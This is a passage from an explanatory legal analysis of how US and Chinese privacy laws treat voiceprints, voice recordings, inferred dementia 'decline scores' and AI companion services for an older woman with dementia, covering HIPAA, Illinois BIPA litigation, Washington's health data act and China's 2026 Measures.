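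Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. Wiepert and colleagues' results would support certifying single recordings shared in a very large collection, but Dufour and colleagues' results would make it hard to justify certifying a speech profile, which links many recordings of one speaker.

Under HIPAA, state law determines who can act for an adult who can't make her own health decisions. This "personal representative" may be someone she named in a health care power of attorney or a court-appointed guardian. If there is neither, most states also let close relatives make medical decisions, so Ruth's daughter may have more authority by default in an American hospital than in an English one. The hospital must give the representative the same rights as the patient over information relevant to the representative's role, but it can refuse if it reasonably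 believes the representative is abusing or endangering the patient.

HIPAA lets Ruth get copies of her hospital records and ask for corrections, but it gives her no right to have them deleted or to sue. It protects her information for 50 years after her death.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gives people more control over a voiceprint than HIPAA does, and lets them sue. A private company that collects one must:

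1. Publish a policy on how long it keeps biometric data and when it destroys it.
2. Tell the person in writing that it is collecting the voiceprint, for what purpose and for how long.
3. Get a written release from the person or her "legally authorized representative". An electronic signature is enough.
4. Destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company if that comes first.

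The company also may not sell the voiceprint, even with consent. A person can seek $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one without proving further harm.

The act does not define "legally authorized representative", but Ruth's daughter surely does not become one by buying a speaker. If the daughter completes the voice ID set-up while Ruth reads the sample phrases, Amazon may have Ruth's voiceprint without a release from anyone entitled to give one. A power of attorney limited to medical treatment might not cover the release, because recognising Ruth so that Alexa can play her favourite station is not treatment.

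The three-year limit is little help to someone who keeps using the device. Whenever Ruth asks the time, she interacts with Amazon again, which postpones the deadline. The limit is more useful after she dies or moves into a care home.

The act excludes information that a provider captures from a patient in a health-care setting, and information that organisations use for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. It therefore does not cover a hospital's voiceprint of Ruth. It is less clear whether her living room counts as a health-care setting when an agency installs a monitor there.

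A bigger gap is that the act probably would not apply to a company that computed a decline score without creating a voiceprint. The act covers biometric identifiers and information based on them that is used to identify a person, and a decline score does not identify anyone.

### The suits against Amazon, Meta and Walmart

In *Wilcosky v. Amazon.com*, which began in 2019, Alexa users allege that Amazon collected their voiceprints through Voice ID without the notice and written consent that Illinois requires. An earlier ruling let the case proceed, and Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed* concluded from it that companies should describe the purpose and duration of collection as specifically as possible.

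On 19 November 2025, the federal court in Chicago partly granted the users' request to sue as a group, in *Amazon Alexa class action certification* (2025). The group has about 1.2 million members, according to *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Loevy filed in a separate suit against Amazon. Legal Newsline reported that Judge Franklin Valderrama agreed with Amazon that the act can't apply to people who enrolled outside Illinois, but accepted that Amazon's own technology could show where users were when they enrolled. At $1,000 per member, damages could reach $1.2 billion, though a court may award less.

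This ruling decided only that the users can bring their claims together, not that Amazon broke the law. A mediation session was set for 29 October 2026, but it is unclear whether it led to an agreement. Ruth would have a claim in this case only if she had enrolled in Voice ID in Illinois, not if she had just given commands to an Echo.

*Delgado v. Meta Platforms* could affect many more recordings. An Illinois Facebook user alleges that Meta took her voiceprint when she used audio functions on Facebook and Messenger. In 2024 Judge Susan Illston let the main claims continue and wrote that recordings someone could use to identify a person are "more than mere 'voice recordings'", according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*. She relied partly on Meta's patents, but left open whether Meta uses the technology they describe. She dismissed some claims, including one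 that Meta had failed to protect the data adequately.

Meta then asked for judgment without a trial. It argued that the act does not cover mere recordings and that it had never used the plaintiff's recordings to identify her (Barnes & Thornburg, *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*). Illston refused in June 2026 because the two sides still disputed whether Meta's voice-processing systems and account data could identify users by voice (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*).

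If courts hold that the ability to identify someone is enough, companies that store speech under named accounts may need written releases even if they never match voices. That would protect people like Ruth well. But the Illinois legislature listed voiceprints, not recordings, and treating every voicemail as a voiceprint would be hard to reconcile with that choice.

Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed in a second suit against Meta, lists earlier payments by the company to settle biometric claims, including $68.5 million over Instagram and $1.4 billion to Texas in 2024. Those settlements concerned faces, but the Texas law also covers voiceprints. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so a Texan in Ruth's position could not sue under it herself.

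The Walmart cases are at an earlier stage, with no reported ruling on whether the retailer collected voiceprints at all. Carol Krupke and Jeanne Thomas allege that Walmart created voiceprints from customer service calls without proper consent, according to TechRepublic's *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls* (2026). The AI Incident Database (2026) describes another proposed class action, in which Amber Smith alleges that an AI system took her voiceprint during three calls to Walmart. The suits matter to anyone who runs automated check-in calls, because a service that recognises an older person by voice would need a release before the first call.

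### Inferred health data in Washington

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers the decline score that the Illinois act leaves out. It protects "consumer health data", which includes health information that a company has inferred from non-health data, by an algorithm or any other means. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that predicts pregnancy from a customer's shopping. Predicting dementia from a customer's requests for the weather would be much the same kind of inference.

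The act also treats voice recordings as biometric data if someone could extract an identifying template from them. It may therefore protect Ruth's recordings before anyone computes a voiceprint.

A company can collect consumer health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent it needs the data to provide something the person has requested. Ruth's request for a timer justifies processing the command, but not scoring her memory. The company needs separate consent to share the data. To sell it, the company needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

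Ruth could also require the company to delete the data and forward her request to everyone who received the data. The act covers Washington residents and anyone whose data a company collects in Washington, and it defines "collecting" to include inferring and deriving data. A woman in Chicago could therefore argue that the act protects her if Amazon computes her score in Seattle.

The act has two weaknesses for someone with dementia. It does not specify who can consent for an adult who lacks capacity, so that depends on the state's general law on guardians and powers of attorney. An individual who sues must also show an injury to her business or property, which is difficult if the score's only effect was that her family started talking about her. The attorney general can sue even if no one has suffered such an injury.

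### Recording conversations at home

A speaker's consent to a voiceprint does not settle whether a device may record her conversations. Under the federal Wiretap Act, a private person can generally record a conversation if one participant agrees. Ruth's consent could therefore cover her conversation with a visiting nurse, but it would not cover one between the nurse and Ruth's daughter in the next room.

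About a dozen states, including Washington, Illinois and California, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. Washington accepts an announcement as a way to obtain consent if the announcement is also recorded. A home-care monitor could make this announcement whenever a visitor arrives, but it is much less useful for Ruth if she forgets it ten minutes later and the recording continues all day.

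American courts have sometimes let parents consent to recording for their minor children. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed this when a parent reasonably believed recording was necessary for the child's welfare. It is uncertain whether a relative could do the same for an adult with dementia, who may have had decades of private conversations with people the relative does not know.

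Illinois has a clearer rule for nursing homes. If a resident's doctor finds that she cannot understand monitoring, a guardian or relative can consent to a camera or microphone for her, but only if she has not objected. The person consenting must first explain the device to her and ask whether she wants it. The law covers only long-term care facilities, but under a similar rule for private homes, Ruth's daughter could not have kept plugging the speaker back in.

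In *Garner v. Amazon.com*, Alexa users allege that Amazon secretly recorded conversations that were not meant for Alexa and broke federal and state wiretapping laws, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm that represents them. In July 2025 the judge allowed registered Alexa users across the country to sue together under Washington's consumer protection law. This decision was also not a finding that Amazon broke the law. Ruth's daughter is a registered user, but Ruth is not.

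### The FTC and the 2023 Alexa case

The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives customers if it promises to delete recordings but keeps them. When a company aims a claim at older people, the FTC considers how older people would understand it. Unfairness is harder to prove because the FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

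These powers could cover a hidden decline score, especially if a company sold it to insurers. But the FTC would have to discover the practice, and it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can still demand changes through a settlement, which can cover derived data as well as recordings. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on data the company had improperly collected from children.

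The best-known smart speaker case also concerned children. In May 2023 the FTC and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete transcripts when parents asked. They also accused it of misleading Alexa users in general about deletion. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to a $25 million penalty, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement required Amazon to delete inactive child profiles and barred it from improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete.

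Most of that penalty case was based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The Act requires companies that collect data from children under 13 to get a parent's consent, let the parent see and delete the data, and keep it only as long as reasonably necessary. No federal law gives adults with dementia equivalent protection.

Extending the children's rules to people with dementia would work badly. A child's date of birth shows when the rules apply, and there is usually an obvious parent to ask. Dementia has no fixed starting date, and a company would need diagnoses or a detector to know which customers had it. Giving relatives the access that parents have would also let Ruth's daughter see conversations that Ruth may want to keep from her.

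The limit on retention, by contrast, does not require anyone to judge a customer's capacity. Congress could require companies to delete every customer's recordings once the companies no longer need them. Ruth would not have to prove that she was impaired to have hers deleted, and a healthy customer could still ask the company to keep his.

### What survived in China's rules for AI companions

China has rules specifically for AI services that imitate human personality and provide emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft, and five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. It has been in force since 15 July. City-Yuwa's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) contains a full Japanese translation.

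The Measures cover companions that offer continuing emotional interaction, by voice or otherwise. They would cover a robot that chats with Ruth every evening. They exclude services such as customer support and question answering if these involve no such interaction. The Measures probably do not apply to foreign providers based outside China, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

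The draft had three rules of particular importance for older users. All three changed.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts | Provider must collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details from minors and older users | Provider must collect these details from users of any age |
| Imitating relatives | Banned for older users | Banned only for minors |
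| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information |

The draft required a provider to notify an older user's emergency contact if her life, health or property was in danger while she used the service. The final version covers users of any age, but requires notification only when a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, or clearly shows signs of a life-threatening crisis such as suicide. A companion that heard Ruth preparing to send her savings to a fraudster might have to alert her daughter. This would require analysing what Ruth said, and the Measures do not specify how much listening is compatible with their requirement to protect her privacy.

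China dropped the ban on imitating an adult user's relatives. A service like South Korea's A.I.ways Call, which imitates family members for people with dementia, could therefore operate there if it met the other requirements. It would have to make clear that users were talking to AI, and could not psychologically manipulate them into harmful decisions. Dropping the ban is reasonable in that a healthy widow might want to hear an imitation of her husband's voice. But a notice that the voice is artificial protects her much better than it protects a woman who forgets the notice and believes her son has called.

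The change to the training rule matters most for speech profiles. China's Personal Information Protection Law treats health and biometric information as sensitive. Both a conversation about dementia tablets and a decline score would qualify. A chat about the weather might not, even though a detector can look for pauses in it. The final rule may therefore let a provider train on ordinary speech without the separate consent that the draft would have required. The general privacy law still applies, so the provider needs another legal basis.

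Users can copy and delete their past conversations, and providers need users' explicit consent to give conversations to third parties unless another law allows it. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed in Legal Daily's *How "Mechanical Companions" Can Pass the Ethics and Safety Test* (2026), argues that buying or activating a robot is not blanket, permanent or irrevocable consent. Zhang also recommends processing data in the home where possible and not storing raw audio long-term. The Measures set no time limit on storage.

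The article on older users is vague. It tells providers to guide these users towards healthy use, display risks prominently, answer their requests for help and protect their rights. In *Precise Regulation of AI Human-Like Interaction Services and Its Realisation*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and propose taking mental state into account. Mental state would be a better criterion than age for dementia, since a 55-year-old with early-onset Alzheimer's disease may need a lot of help. But a provider would need health data about its users to apply it.

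Another commentary, Legal Daily's *Improving the Protection of Rights in Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), suggests separate controls for the features that most affect emotional attachment. These controls would help all users without requiring a diagnosis, although a person with dementia might need someone else to set them.

The penalties in the Measures are small. Where no other law sets a punishment, fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or refusal to correct a problem, and can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Fines under the Personal Information Protection Law can be far larger, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

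### Consent and inferences in the two countries

China's Civil Code lets a guardian act for an adult who lacks capacity. Her spouse comes first, then her parents and children, but she can choose a guardian in writing while she still has capacity. The guardian must respect her real wishes as far as possible and let her handle whatever she can manage herself. Neither the privacy law nor the Measures set out a specific procedure for an impaired adult's consent to data use, though both have one for children under 14.

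| Holder | Who may consent for an impaired adult | What happens to a decline score |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Personal representative under state law | HIPAA protects it, but the hospital may use it for treatment without consent |
| Company in Illinois | Legally authorised representative, for a voiceprint | The biometric act probably does not cover it |
| Company in Washington | Whoever has authority under general state law | The company needs consent unless the person requested a service that requires it |
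| AI companion provider in China | Guardian | It is sensitive personal information, and training on it needs separate consent |

In either country, Ruth could avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing a representative while she is well, in a document that names her voice recordings. Her representative may not be able to deal with Amazon under an American power of attorney that covers only medical treatment, or see a decline score at the hospital under one that covers only money.
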